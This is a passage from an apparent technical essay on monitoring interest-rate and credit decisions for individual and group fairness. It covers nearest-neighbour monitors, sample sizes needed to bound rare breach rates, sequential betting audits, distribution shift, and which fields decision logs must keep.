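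A monitor for the margin norm can still discard some old decisions. Suppose three borrowers with identical details pay 6.10%, 6.20% and 6.30%. A new comparable borrower must get a rate within 0.25 points of all three. The 6.10% loan caps the new rate at 6.35%, and the 6.30% loan requires at least 6.05%. The 6.20% loan allows anything from 5.95% to 6.45%, so it adds no restriction and the monitor can drop it. Finkbeiner and colleagues automated this kind of pruning, which greatly reduced memory use for some security requirements. It would help a mortgage lender less, because few borrowers have identical details.

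The form of the norm can also reduce the number of comparisons. The margin norm is symmetric, since comparing Anna with Carla gives the same result as comparing Carla with Anna, so each pair needs to be checked only once. It is also reflexive, since no borrower's rate differs from itself, so no decision needs to be compared with itself. For 100,000 decisions, this reduces the number of comparisons from 10 billion to about 5 billion.

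The margin norm is not transitive, since Anna's and Carla's rates are both within the margin of Ben's but not of each other's. A monitor therefore can't check each new decision against just one reference case, as it could under a transitive norm, such as one requiring the same rate for every borrower.

### A monitor that searches for neighbours

Gupta and colleagues built a tool called Clemont that monitors norms of this form. It needs only the decision system's inputs and outputs. The user sets the largest distance at which two inputs count as similar and the largest permitted difference between their outputs.

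When Carla's application arrives with its rate of 6.40%, such a monitor would search its store for every earlier applicant within the set distance and find Anna and Ben. It would report Anna, whose rate differs from Carla's by 0.30 points, but not Ben, whose rate differs by only 0.10. Gupta and colleagues call the reported cases the witness set and suggest that human experts examine it. The monitor would then add Carla's decision to the store. If the witness set is empty after every decision, the record contains no breach.

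Finding all stored points within a set distance of a new point is an old problem in computer science, known as fixed-radius nearest neighbour search. Gupta and colleagues reduce checking the norm to this problem by defining the distance between two decisions as infinite if their outputs are close enough. The search then returns only cases that breach the norm. For yes-or-no decisions, this means comparing a new approval only with past refusals, and vice versa.

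The simplest search method, brute force, compares the new case with every stored one. The computation this takes is proportional to the number of stored cases times the number of features, which are the details recorded about each applicant. Other methods index the stored cases in advance so that the search can skip most of them.

A k-d tree is an index that repeatedly divides the cases in two, for instance by income above or below $5,000, and then by loan size within each half. A search can skip any branch that is too far away. With n stored cases and d features, the number of cases it has to visit grows roughly as n^(1 − 1/d), plus the number of neighbours it finds. For a million cases, ignoring constant factors, this gives about 1,000 visits with two features, 10,000 with three, 100,000 with six and 630,000 with 30. With 30 features, the tree therefore saves little over checking every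 case.

Another method, sorting-based nearest neighbour search, gives each case a number, chosen so that two cases whose numbers are far apart must themselves be far apart. It sorts the cases by this number, discards those whose numbers are too far from that of the case being checked, and compares the rest by brute force. It works with ordinary straight-line distance, but not with a rule that sets a separate limit for each feature.

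These indexes suit a fixed collection, but a monitor's store grows with every decision, and rebuilding the index each time would be too slow. Gupta and colleagues therefore divide the store into a long-term memory with an index and a short-term memory without one. If the monitor rebuilds the index after every 10,000 decisions, it never searches more than 10,000 cases by brute force. Rebuilding more often shortens the brute-force search but takes more time overall.

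They also developed a method that can add cases one at a time. It divides each numerical feature into bands as wide as the permitted difference and records which combinations of bands have occurred in a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure. If the new applicant's combination and all neighbouring ones are empty, there are no comparable cases. Cases in the same combination are always comparable, but cases in neighbouring ones may not be, so the monitor checks their exact values. The log with $100 income bands left the same uncertainty but lacked the exact figures needed to resolve it.

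When each feature has its own limit, several processors can share the work. One can find the past cases that match on income and loan size while another finds those that match on age and property value. The comparable cases are the ones that both processors find.

### What the monitor found

Gupta and colleagues tested individual fairness on the German Credit data, the COMPAS records on reoffending, and Adult, a public census dataset for predicting income. They took an ordinary model and one trained to be fair from each of two earlier projects, *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunovic and colleagues, 2020) and *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023). The table shows the percentage of decisions that conflicted with at least one earlier decision about a similar person.

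| Dataset | Records | Features | Ruoss, ordinary | Ruoss, fair | Khedr, ordinary | Khedr, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 31 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Adult | 48,800 | 15 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 2.5% |
| COMPAS | 6,200 | 18 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 40.6% |

Training for fairness never made the result worse, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that it helps in practice. But the benefit varied greatly: Khedr and Shoukry's method removed almost nine-tenths of the conflicts on Adult but only about a quarter of those on COMPAS. Even on Adult, conflicts remained for 2.5% of people, or about 1,220.

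The choice of project mattered more than the fairness training. On COMPAS, the ordinary model from Ruoss and colleagues conflicted with earlier decisions 1.8% of the time, while Khedr and Shoukry's fair model did so 40.6% of the time. Gupta and colleagues do not explain this gap. A lender that knows only that its model had fairness training could therefore get almost any of these results.

The percentages are shares of decisions, and they depend on the order in which people apply. Suppose 100 applicants are all comparable, and a model approves 99 and refuses one. If the refused applicant comes first, each of the 99 approvals conflicts with an earlier decision, so the monitor flags 99% of decisions. If she comes last, it flags only her refusal, or 1%. In both cases, 2% of pairs conflict. A high figure such as 55.4% could therefore come from many scattered conflicts or from a smaller number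 of odd decisions early in the sequence.

The rates also tend to rise as the record grows, because later decisions have more earlier ones to conflict with. This makes it risky to compare the datasets. COMPAS has far fewer records than Adult but higher rates, so size cannot be the main reason for that difference.

A conflict rate that rounds to 0.0% means no conflicts in 1,000 records, but it could mean as many as 24 in 48,800. The table also omits how many decisions had a comparable predecessor, so a zero might mean either that the model was consistent or that the monitor had few decisions to compare. On German Credit, one ordinary model's 2.9% conflict rate means that at least 29 decisions had comparable predecessors, but there may not have been many more.

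Two people counted as similar if no feature differed by more than 0.16. If features are scaled from 0 to 1 and ages run from 20 to 70, this allows an age difference of up to eight years. Features with only the values 0 and 1 would have to match exactly. Gupta and colleagues say that their monitors always give correct answers, but this means correct under the chosen definition of similarity, so a flagged pair may still differ in some way that justifies the different decisions.

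These tests covered predictions with two possible categories, although Gupta and colleagues think the method would extend easily to numerical outputs such as interest rates. They ran the monitor on existing datasets, so they did not show how a working lender would use it. They also left for later the case where a new application arrives before the monitor has finished checking the last one.

### The cost of searching

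Aler Tubella and colleagues expected that comparing each decision with all the bank's earlier ones would be very inefficient. But with a million earlier decisions and 30 features per applicant, checking a new decision by brute force takes 30 million feature comparisons, which is little work for a computer.

On Adult, brute force took an average of 0.69 milliseconds per decision on a laptop, or about 34 seconds for all 48,800 decisions. Those decisions form about 1.2 billion pairs, each compared on 15 features, so the laptop made roughly 530 million feature comparisons a second. If that speed held with 30 features, checking one applicant against a million precedents would take about 0.06 seconds, and checking all 5 billion pairs among 100,000 decisions would take under five minutes.

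For datasets of this size, brute force was mostly faster than the more sophisticated methods. On Adult, the k-d tree took 1.21 milliseconds per decision, and the method based on binary decision diagrams took 5.38. Gupta and colleagues write that brute force beat the alternatives in every category, but their figures include small exceptions. On German Credit, for example, the k-d tree took 0.30 milliseconds and brute force took 0.31. Memory was not a problem, since none of the fairness tests needed more than 360 megabytes.

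The size of the monitored model doesn't matter, because the monitor doesn't use the model's internals. Gupta and colleagues also monitored image classifiers with more than 350 million parameters, far more than static verification can handle. But the number of features does matter. For images with 150,500 features, brute force took 0.26 seconds per image and needed 64 gigabytes of memory.

Computing time becomes an obstacle when there are many more decisions. Suppose a card company approves or declines a million payments a day and keeps a year's worth, or 365 million. With 30 features, each new payment would need about 11 billion feature comparisons, which would take the laptop about 20 seconds, while a new payment arrives every 0.09 seconds. The company would need to use an index, add computers or keep decisions for less time. It could also use an approximate search, but this may miss breaches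 or report false ones. In a test with 10.5 million artificial decisions, the binary decision diagrams were the fastest method when there were few features and the definition of similarity was broad.

A mortgage lender makes far fewer decisions and has days to make each one. If it has complete records and a fixed formula for similarity, the effort of searching does not explain why the margin norm would be hard to monitor.

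### Why silence is weak evidence

A monitor that can quickly search a million precedents may still find none to compare with a new applicant's case. Suppose the applicant matches one past case in ten on each feature, and the features are independent. Each additional feature then removes nine-tenths of the remaining cases.

| Features that must match | Comparable cases expected among 1 million |
|---|---|
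| 3 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0001 |

With six features, applicants would have one comparable case each on average, but about 37% would have none. With ten features, only about one applicant in 10,000 would have any.

Suppose this lender handles 5,000 applications a year and compares them on ten features. It can expect one comparable pair every two years, on average. Even if the network broke the margin norm for every comparable pair, the monitor would report no violations in about six years out of ten. In those years, the regulator could not distinguish this lender from one that always complies.

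Real features are not independent. People with higher incomes tend to take out larger loans, so an applicant who matches a past case on one is more likely to match it on the other. The true number of comparable cases could therefore be much higher than in the table, but they would not be spread evenly. An employee with an average income and an ordinary house may have thousands of comparable cases, while a self-employed applicant with an unusual property may have none. The monitor can then check the first applicant's treatment thoroughly but cannot check the second's, even though a network may well make larger errors in unusual cases because it has fewer examples to learn from.

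In their method with bands, Gupta and colleagues expect that most new inputs will have no earlier inputs to compare with in the same or neighbouring bands. This makes the monitor fast, because it can stop at once in those cases. It also means that when the monitor reports nothing, the reason is usually that it had nothing to compare.

A lender could find more pairs to compare by matching applicants on fewer features or allowing larger differences between them. But if it matches them only on age, income and loan size, the monitor will flag pairs who got different decisions because one applicant had large debts and the other had none. The lender has to choose between missing real breaches and reporting differences that have a good explanation.

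An experiment by Chalupa and colleagues shows how quickly a monitor can run out of comparisons. They simulated a robot moving on a grid of 100 cells, divided into larger areas. The robot received a secret target cell and a public list of areas to pass through. An observer could see only which area the robot was in. The norm required any two runs with the same public list to show the observer the same sequence of areas, because a difference could reveal something about the secret target.

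A monitor that only observed runs needed two with the same list to find a breach. Such pairs became rarer as the lists grew longer. The monitor sometimes needed hundreds of runs, and with lists of more than nine areas it never found a breach before stopping at 2,048 runs. The robot was still breaking the norm, but the monitor had no suitable pair to compare. A monitor that could construct extra runs with the same list usually found a breach after observing only one or two runs.

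## Estimating how often the norm is broken

A clean record cannot prove that a lender will never break the margin norm, but it can support the weaker conclusion that breaches are rare. One bad pair is enough to disprove the claim that breaches never happen, but they could still be rare. To judge whether they are, the monitor has to estimate the breach rate from a sample, and the estimate can be wrong by chance.

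### From "never" to "rarely"

Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, weaken Dwork's condition in this way. Let h(x) be the chance that a model approves applicant x. For two people x and x′ picked at random from the population, they require:

Pr[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ] ≤ α

Here γ (gamma) is a small addition to the permitted difference, and α (alpha) is the share of pairs that may exceed it. When both are zero, the condition covers every pair. A model that is fair to every pair in a training sample may still be unfair to people outside it. But Rothblum and Yona prove that if a model of limited complexity is approximately fair on a large enough sample, it is very likely to be approximately fair in the whole population.

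The weaker norm leaves small groups unprotected, as its proponents acknowledge. If α, the share of pairs in which the norm may be broken, is 1%, a lender could treat 0.4% of its applicants however it liked, because pairs that include at least one of them make up only about 0.8% of all pairs.

For a threshold rule like the margin norm, the violation rate should also be measured as a share of comparable pairs, rather than of all pairs. Suppose only one random pair in a million is comparable, as in the earlier example with six features. A lender that broke the norm for every comparable pair would then break it for only 0.0001% of all pairs, and would pass with almost any α.

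### How many checks a low rate takes

Suppose a share p of comparable pairs break the norm, and the monitor checks n independent pairs. The chance that it finds no breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% after 2,995 checks. About 3,000 checks without a breach therefore support a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were 0.1% or higher, at most one in 20 such samples would contain no breach.

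For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, if none of them finds a breach. If some do, the monitor needs a larger sample to support the same limit.

| Breaches found | Checks for a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

No finite sample can establish that the norm is never broken. Even 3,000 checks may be impractical, since a lender that finds one comparable pair of applicants every two years would need 6,000 years to complete them. A lender with many similar customers can collect pairs quickly, but they will mostly be ordinary applicants.

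### Pairs that share an applicant

A group of 78 applicants who are all comparable with one another forms 3,003 pairs. Each applicant belongs to 77 of these pairs, so the pairs are not independent and provide less information about how often the norm is broken than 3,003 independent pairs would.

Suppose the network gives 1% of applicants the same odd rate, well outside the margin of everyone else's. Almost 2% of comparable pairs then break the norm, about 20 times the limit. The chance that a group of 78 contains nobody with the odd rate is 0.99⁷⁸, or about 46%. In nearly half of such groups, the monitor would find no violations among the 3,003 pairs and wrongly conclude that fewer than 0.1% of pairs break the norm.

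Rothblum and Yona avoid this problem by using each person in only one pair. The 78 applicants then give 39 independent checks, and 3,000 checks require 6,000 applicants. The monitor must choose the pairs before seeing the interest rates, because otherwise it could select pairs that happen to agree.

Pairing people off also changes what the monitor estimates. Suppose a lender has one group of 1,000 comparable applicants and 100 separate groups of ten. The large group accounts for 99% of all comparable pairs but only half of the pairs after matching. If breaches are more common in the small groups, the breach rate will be higher among the matched pairs than among all comparable pairs. Both rates are correct, but the lender and the monitor need to agree on which one the norm limits.

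They also have to choose between counting pairs and counting decisions. In the earlier example of one refusal among 100 comparable applicants, only 2% of pairs conflict, but every decision belongs to at least one conflicting pair. The lender could remove every conflict by changing one decision. Anyone setting a limit of 0.1% therefore needs to say what it is a percentage of.

### Looking repeatedly at a growing record

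A monitor in operation tests repeatedly, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a regulator tests a lender every month on new data, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Even if the lender complies, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the regulator instead tests the whole record to date each month, successive tests share data, so this chance grows more slowly, but it still grows. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test as data arrive is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

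A lender could exploit the same effect by restarting its count after every breach. Even with a true breach rate of 0.1%, it would get 3,000 clean checks in a row after about 19,000 checks on average.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that report a range for the true value after each observation, with one of two guarantees. If a monitor is pointwise sound, the range it reports at any one moment has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true value. If it is uniformly sound, there is a 95% chance that every range it reports, including all future ones, contains the true value.

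The difference matters because a pointwise sound monitor can be certain to make a mistake eventually. Henzinger and colleagues prove this for a fair coin. After each toss, their monitor calculates a range that has at least the promised chance of containing the true average. But the observed average keeps fluctuating, and if the tosses continue forever, then with probability 1 it will eventually stray far enough for the range to miss the true average.

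Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give formulas for both kinds of range when the underlying rate stays constant. With t observations and an error chance of δ, the pointwise range extends √(log(2/δ) / 2t) on either side of the estimate. The uniform range extends √(1.1 × (2 log(π log(t)/√6) + log(2/δ)) / t). With δ at 5%, they give these results:

| Observations | Right at one moment | Right at every moment |
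|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.1 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.4 points | ±1.0 point |

Continuous monitoring thus makes the range a little over twice as wide. Both formulas work poorly for rare breaches because they have to hold for any rate, including 50%. The pointwise formula needs about 1.8 million observations to reach ±0.1 percentage points, whereas 3,000 checks that find no breach are enough to bound the rate below 0.1%.

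*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) offers a test that suits rare events and lets the auditor check after every result. An imaginary sceptic starts with $1 and, before each result, bets that the system is unfair. The auditor can raise an alarm if the balance reaches $20. If the system is fair, the bets make no money on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that the balance has at most a 5% chance of ever getting that high.

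The test compares groups, but the same method can test a breach rate. Suppose the norm allows breaches in 0.1% of comparable pairs. Each breach could multiply the sceptic's balance by 5, and each clean check could multiply it by about 0.996. If the true rate is 0.1%, these bets break even. If it is 0.5%, the balance reaches $20 after about 740 checks on average.

A lender that wants to show its rate is below 0.1% can bet the other way. If it stakes all its money on each check being clean, it reaches $20 after 2,995 clean checks, the same number as before, but a single breach loses everything. The 5% guarantee doesn't cover starting again with a new dollar, which is the trick described above. A more cautious bet takes about 6,000 clean checks to reach $20, but each breach adds only about 1,400 to that number.

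Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated ordinary tests on credit-default, census and health-insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test after each batch gave far too many false alarms. Halving the permitted error with each new batch reduced them but delayed detection. Betting kept to the specified error rate and almost always had the fastest detection at any given rate of false alarms.

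None of these methods can estimate a breach rate from files that an auditor picked because they looked suspicious. Zhou and colleagues show that such an audit can still support valid conclusions about whether some sizeable group gets poor results, sometimes from as few as 20 observations, but not about the average. Passing the audit rules out such a group only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found one.

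### An audit with a tolerance

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, measured how many queries an audit needs when a norm allows a small gap. They trained neural networks on the Adult census data and a 2018 survey of Californians to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The norm allowed a gap of up to 5 percentage points between men and women.

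They tested two versions of this norm. Statistical parity compares how often the network predicts a high income for each sex. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people who actually have a high income.

The auditor queried people in random order. After each query, a program compared how well a gap above 5 points and a smaller gap fitted the results. The audit stopped when one fitted sufficiently better than the other, after 4,000 queries, or when there was nobody left to query. Pitsiorlas and colleagues repeated each audit 20 times with three kinds of access: to the network's yes-or-no decisions, to its scores between 0 and 1, or to its logits, the raw numbers it converts into scores. The table gives the average number of queries for the larger of their two ordinary networks.

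| Data and norm | Actual gap | Decisions | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, statistical parity | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| California, statistical parity | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| California, equal opportunity | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329 (inconclusive) |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751 (inconclusive) | 2,757 (inconclusive) | 2,512 (inconclusive) |

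The number of queries an audit needed depended more on how far the gap was from the tolerance than on the kind of access. Chugg and colleagues derive a limit on their test's expected sample size that grows roughly as 1/(Δ − ε)², with an additional logarithmic factor, where Δ is the true gap and ε the tolerance. The two statistical-parity gaps exceed the tolerance by 12.2 and 4.2 points, so by this formula the second audit should take about 11 times as many queries as the first. With access to decisions only, it took about 12 times as many.

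Many audits were inconclusive when the gap was close to the tolerance. Audits that used only decisions were inconclusive 25% of the time for the 9.2-point gap and 80% of the time for the 7.5-point gap. Audits rarely gave a wrong answer, but two of the 20 equal-opportunity audits of the smaller network on the Californian data failed it when it should have passed.

It is hard to confirm that a breach rate is just below a limit. If a lender's true rate is 0.09% and the limit is 0.1%, 3,000 checks will turn up about three breaches on average, which doesn't show whether the lender complies. The lender would need roughly 240,000 independent checks to have an even chance of showing that it does.

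Access to scores or logits helped in the statistical-parity audits, but it meant the auditor tested differences in those values rather than in decisions. Suppose a network gives every man a score of 0.51 and every woman 0.49, and accepts anyone above 0.50. The average scores differ by 0.02, while the acceptance rates differ by 100 percentage points. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore call these audits proxies. They also say that the audits' stopping rules don't guarantee exact error rates.

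The researchers also compared the sequential audits with one that always used the full budget. For the 7.5-point gap, the fixed audit was right every time and the sequential one only 20% of the time. But the fixed audit could not have been wrong, because it queried all 3,362 people in the pool, the same people the researchers had used to calculate the correct answer. The sequential audit treated them as a sample and required stronger evidence. A regulator with a lender's complete records can likewise either count past breaches exactly or estimate future ones.

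### Monitors that compare groups

Most statistical monitors for fairness compare averages between groups, so they need only running counts. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) describes such monitors built in RTLola, a language for describing calculations on a continuous stream of data. The monitors update each group's approval rate as decisions arrive and raise an alarm if the rates differ by more than a set amount.

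Early results could easily set off an alarm about unequal approval rates. If the first man is approved and the first woman is refused, the gap is 100 percentage points. Baumeister and colleagues therefore start each group with some imaginary applicants. With 24 per group, half of them approved, the first two real decisions give rates of 13/25 and 12/25, a gap of only 4 points. The imaginary applicants affect the rates less as real ones accumulate.

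With a threshold of 10 points, this monitor raised alarms continuously after about 85 steps in a simulated hiring process that accepted 50% of men and 20% of women. It raised none when the process accepted half of each group. The monitor has no formal error guarantee, so its users have to tune the threshold and the number of imaginary applicants, for instance by simulation.

Some group norms also depend on later events. On the COMPAS data, the monitor compared how often the program wrongly rated Black and white defendants as high-risk. Data on who had reoffended took two years to become available, and the monitor then detected a gap in less than a month. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) mentions that loan defaults may also be known very late. For the margin norm, however, a monitor can compare two interest rates as soon as the lender offers them.

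In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) made these monitors easier to write and added live charts. Users can calculate rates over the full history or a recent period. The researchers tried FairMon on the Google Play Store's content-moderation decisions from December 2025, which Google had reported to an EU database. Automated systems consistently made more than 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends.

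A lender can pass such a monitor and still break the margin norm often. Suppose a lender ignores every application and tosses a coin, offering 6% for heads and 7% for tails. Men and women both pay 6.5% on average, so the group monitor finds no lasting gap. Yet half of all comparable pairs get rates one point apart, which is four times the margin. A lender that approves half of each group at random would also show no gap between groups while treating many comparable applicants differently.

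The coin gives each applicant the same chance, but the margin norm limits the difference between the rates that borrowers actually get. Carla pays the higher rate for the whole term of her loan, whatever her chances were. Rothblum and Yona would say that the coin treats everyone alike, because their norm compares chances, and they point out that giving everyone the same chance satisfies it perfectly.

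Comparing only men and women with similar incomes doesn't solve the problem, because the coin would still give both groups the same average. A monitor can also make the opposite error if women in the applicant pool have lower incomes, because a lender can then keep every comparable pair within the margin and still approve fewer women.

Henzinger and colleagues describe a statistical monitor that comes closer to comparing individuals. It examines the last ten events in a stream of applications and decisions, and checks whether two applicants from different groups with the same credit score got different answers. It can estimate how often this happens without storing the whole history. But it doesn't compare applicants from the same group or applicants further apart in the stream. If Anna applied in March and Carla in June, the monitor would have discarded Anna's rate long before Carla got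 hers.

### When the applicants or the network change

An estimate from past decisions applies to future ones only if conditions stay similar. Suppose 3,000 checks found no breaches, but all involved employees. The next year, a fifth of the comparable pairs involve self-employed applicants, and 2% of those pairs break the norm. The overall breach rate is now at least 0.4%, four times the upper limit that the old sample supported, although the network hasn't changed. Statisticians call a change in the mix of inputs covariate shift, and *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) lists it among several kinds of shift. Retraining the network can also change the breach rate.

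Cano and colleagues show that no monitor can handle every possible change. Their example is a coin that always lands tails until some unknown toss, then always heads. A monitor can count past tails exactly but cannot predict whether the switch will ever come. A lender's next software update could change its decisions in the same way.

A monitor can do more if it is given some information about how the system changes. In another example, a process tosses one of two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. It usually keeps the same coin but occasionally switches, so heads and tails balance over the long run. If no switch happened for a long time, a monitor that assumed a single coin would report a strong bias with high confidence. To avoid this, the monitor needs an upper limit on how long the process takes to settle into its long-run pattern.

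Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, consider a bank whose lending decisions change its customers' credit scores. A borrower's score might rise by one point if she repays and fall by one if she defaults, which moves the average of a group of N people by 1/N. Their monitor tracks the current gap between two groups' average scores, provided it is given a function for the effect of each event. Nobody has such a function for the effect of retraining on how often a neural network breaks a norm.

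Other methods are designed to detect a change after it happens. Chugg and colleagues used a fair model for 400 steps and then replaced it with an unfair one, and their betting test still detected the problem without too many false alarms. The test is guaranteed to detect unfairness only if it persists, so it may miss a temporary gap. A long clean period can also delay detection if the bets never adapt. With the fixed bets in the breach-rate example, 2,000 clean checks would shrink the sceptic's dollar to about $0.0003. If the rate then rose to 0.5%, the alarm would take about 2,700 further checks instead of 740.

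CUSUM (cumulative sum) avoids that delay by ignoring past good behaviour. It keeps a running total of how far each measurement exceeds an allowance, and never lets the total fall below zero. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applies it to gaps between groups, with an allowance of 0.11 and an alarm when the total passes 0.1. If the gap rises to 0.15, each measurement adds 0.04, and the third sets off the alarm. The study tested this only on simulated changes. *KAISEN* (2026) uses CUSUM for medical risk models and reports the detection delay and the average time between false alarms, but describes the work as an initial probe.

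A simpler remedy is to use only recent decisions, as FairMon allows, but this shrinks the sample. Suppose a lender collects 3,000 independent comparable pairs a year, and none breaks the norm. The full year supports a rate below 0.1%, but the last 90 days contain only about 740 pairs and support a rate below 0.4%. If the lender also retrains its network every 90 days, it can't collect enough pairs from any one version to support the 0.1% figure.

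## What records leave out and what access a monitor needs

To estimate the breach rate of one version of a network, a monitor has to know which version set each interest rate, and a lender's log may not include this. Under the general test in Janssen's *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a record can settle a question only if its contents are enough to determine the answer. For example, a log may show that a program sent a message and had permission to do so. If it doesn't show whether the message contained protected data, it can't establish whether protected data left the company. Protecting the log against tampering doesn't supply the missing information.

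Janssen excludes fairness from this test on the grounds that it is a pattern across many decisions. But the margin norm also involves yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether Anna and Carla were comparable and got rates more than 0.25 points apart, and the test works well for those.

### What the log must hold

A log needs six items for each decision. The table gives an example of the mistake a monitor could make without each one.

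| Missing item | What happened | False verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the network received them | Anna earned $5,040 and Carla $5,090, but the lender later updated Carla's file to $5,600 | The two were not comparable, so there was no breach |
| Raw output | The network set 6.14% and 6.36%, and the lender rounded them to 6.1% and 6.4% | The network exceeded the margin |
| Final decision | The same, but the log stops at the network's output | The customers' rates were within the margin |
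| Model version | Of 3,000 clean checks, 2,900 involved a version the lender has since replaced | The current version's breach rate is below 0.1% |
| Time | One borrower got 3.50% when the central bank's rate was 1%, and another got 6.50% when it was 4% | The rates broke a norm that limits differences in the premium over the central bank's rate |
| Override | The network offered Carla 6.30%, and a manager raised it to 6.40% | An automatic rule caused the breach |

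In the model-version example, the 100 checks of the current version support only a breach rate below about 3%.

A monitor can often detect a breach without the raw output, the model version or the override record, but it needs them to find the cause. The breach may come from the network, a rounding rule or a manager who raised rates, and each needs a different fix.

The network's inputs can also be wrong. Suppose a clerk typed Carla's income as $5,900 instead of $5,090. A monitor that used only the inputs would treat her and Anna as not comparable, although their real incomes were $50 apart. If the log also holds the corrected figure, the monitor can report the breach and trace it to the typing error.

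The log must cover every offer, including those customers turned down. If Carla found 6.40% too expensive and went to another bank, a log of completed loans would omit her and the breach.

Existing log formats often have gaps. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) surveyed more than 25 and found none that covered all of the model, the rules around it, its links with other systems and the human oversight. The closest one recorded the inputs, result and version of a set of rules, but left out details of the model and any human override. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, checks whether logs include the time, a reference to the input, the output and the operator, and flags logs that don't identify the system's version. An international standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a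 final draft in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026).

Solozobov suggests saving space by keeping full evidence only for high-stakes decisions and a sample of fuller records for some others. Sampling has little effect on monitoring a single-decision norm, since a random tenth of the files still gives a fair estimate of how often the lender breaks the 30%-of-income rule. It makes a pairwise norm much harder to monitor, because the monitor needs both files in a pair. If each file has a 10% chance of being kept, the lender keeps both files for only 1% of pairs, or about 30 of 3,000 comparable pairs.

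If an AI agent reaches a decision in several steps, the log may also need to include the random choices it made. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) built an artificial four-step process in which looking up a piece of information was decisive and two other steps had no effect. Rerunning the process from one of the irrelevant steps with new random choices made that step appear exactly as important as the lookup, because the later steps changed too. When the rerun reused the original random choices, the irrelevant steps correctly showed no effect. But in about one run in ten, the decisive step also appeared to have no effect, so even a complete log may not identify the cause of a breach.

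### Data the lender may not have

Some norms require facts that the lender never collected or cannot yet know.

| Norm | Needs protected attributes | Needs repayment outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if payments are below 30% of income | No | No |
| Margin norm | No | No |
| Equal approval rates for men and women | Yes | No |
| Equal approval rates for men and women who would repay | Yes | Yes |

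*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) draws the same distinction between fairness measures that need outcomes and those that don't. Individual fairness, the family that includes the margin norm, doesn't need outcomes.

Missing outcomes are a serious problem for the last norm in the table because the lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 women, and 570 of them repay. If none of the 400 refused women would have repaid, the lender approved 100% of the women who would. If all 400 would have repaid, it approved only 570 out of 970, or 59%. The true rate could be anywhere between 59% and 100%. If the range for men overlaps this one, the monitor cannot tell which group the lender treated better.

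Even for approved borrowers, the outcome may take years to appear. A borrower can repay for nine years and default in the tenth, by which time the lender has probably replaced the network. A monitor can use defaults in the first two years instead, but it is then monitoring a different norm.

Protected attributes may be missing because the lender never asked for them. A monitor could guess them from names or addresses, but wrong guesses make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose two groups are equally large, their approval rates differ by 10 percentage points, and the monitor assigns 20% of each group to the other. If the errors are unrelated to the decisions, the measured gap is 6 points.

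The margin norm avoids both problems. A monitor would need protected attributes only if the measure of similarity used them, or to check whether the breaches mostly affected one group. But because the norm doesn't depend on outcomes, monitoring it cannot show whether a rate reflects the borrower's real risk. A lender could overcharge Anna, Ben and Carla equally without breaching the norm.

### Keeping files and deleting them

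The margin norm requires the lender to keep old files for comparison, which conflicts with limits on storing personal data. The record-keeping requirements in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) include a deletion policy that keeps only necessary records, in line with the GDPR.

Deleting files early can prevent a monitor from comparing most pairs of similar applicants. Suppose applications arrive steadily for five years, and comparable applicants are no more likely to apply close together than far apart. If the lender deletes each file after six months, the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs, the monitor can compare only pairs who applied within six months of each other. These make up 1 − (1 − 6/60)², or 19%, of all comparable pairs.

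The norm determines which files are necessary. If only decisions from the last 90 days count as precedents, the lender needs each file for 90 days plus the time it takes to run the check. If every earlier decision counts, every file stays useful indefinitely, and the lender will find it hard to justify either deleting any or keeping them all. So whoever writes the norm also decides, perhaps without noticing, how long the lender must store personal data.

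Removing names and addresses helps protect applicants' privacy, and the monitor doesn't need those details. But an exact income, age, property value and application date may together still identify someone. Replacing exact figures with bands makes this less likely, though it leads to the undefined verdicts described earlier.

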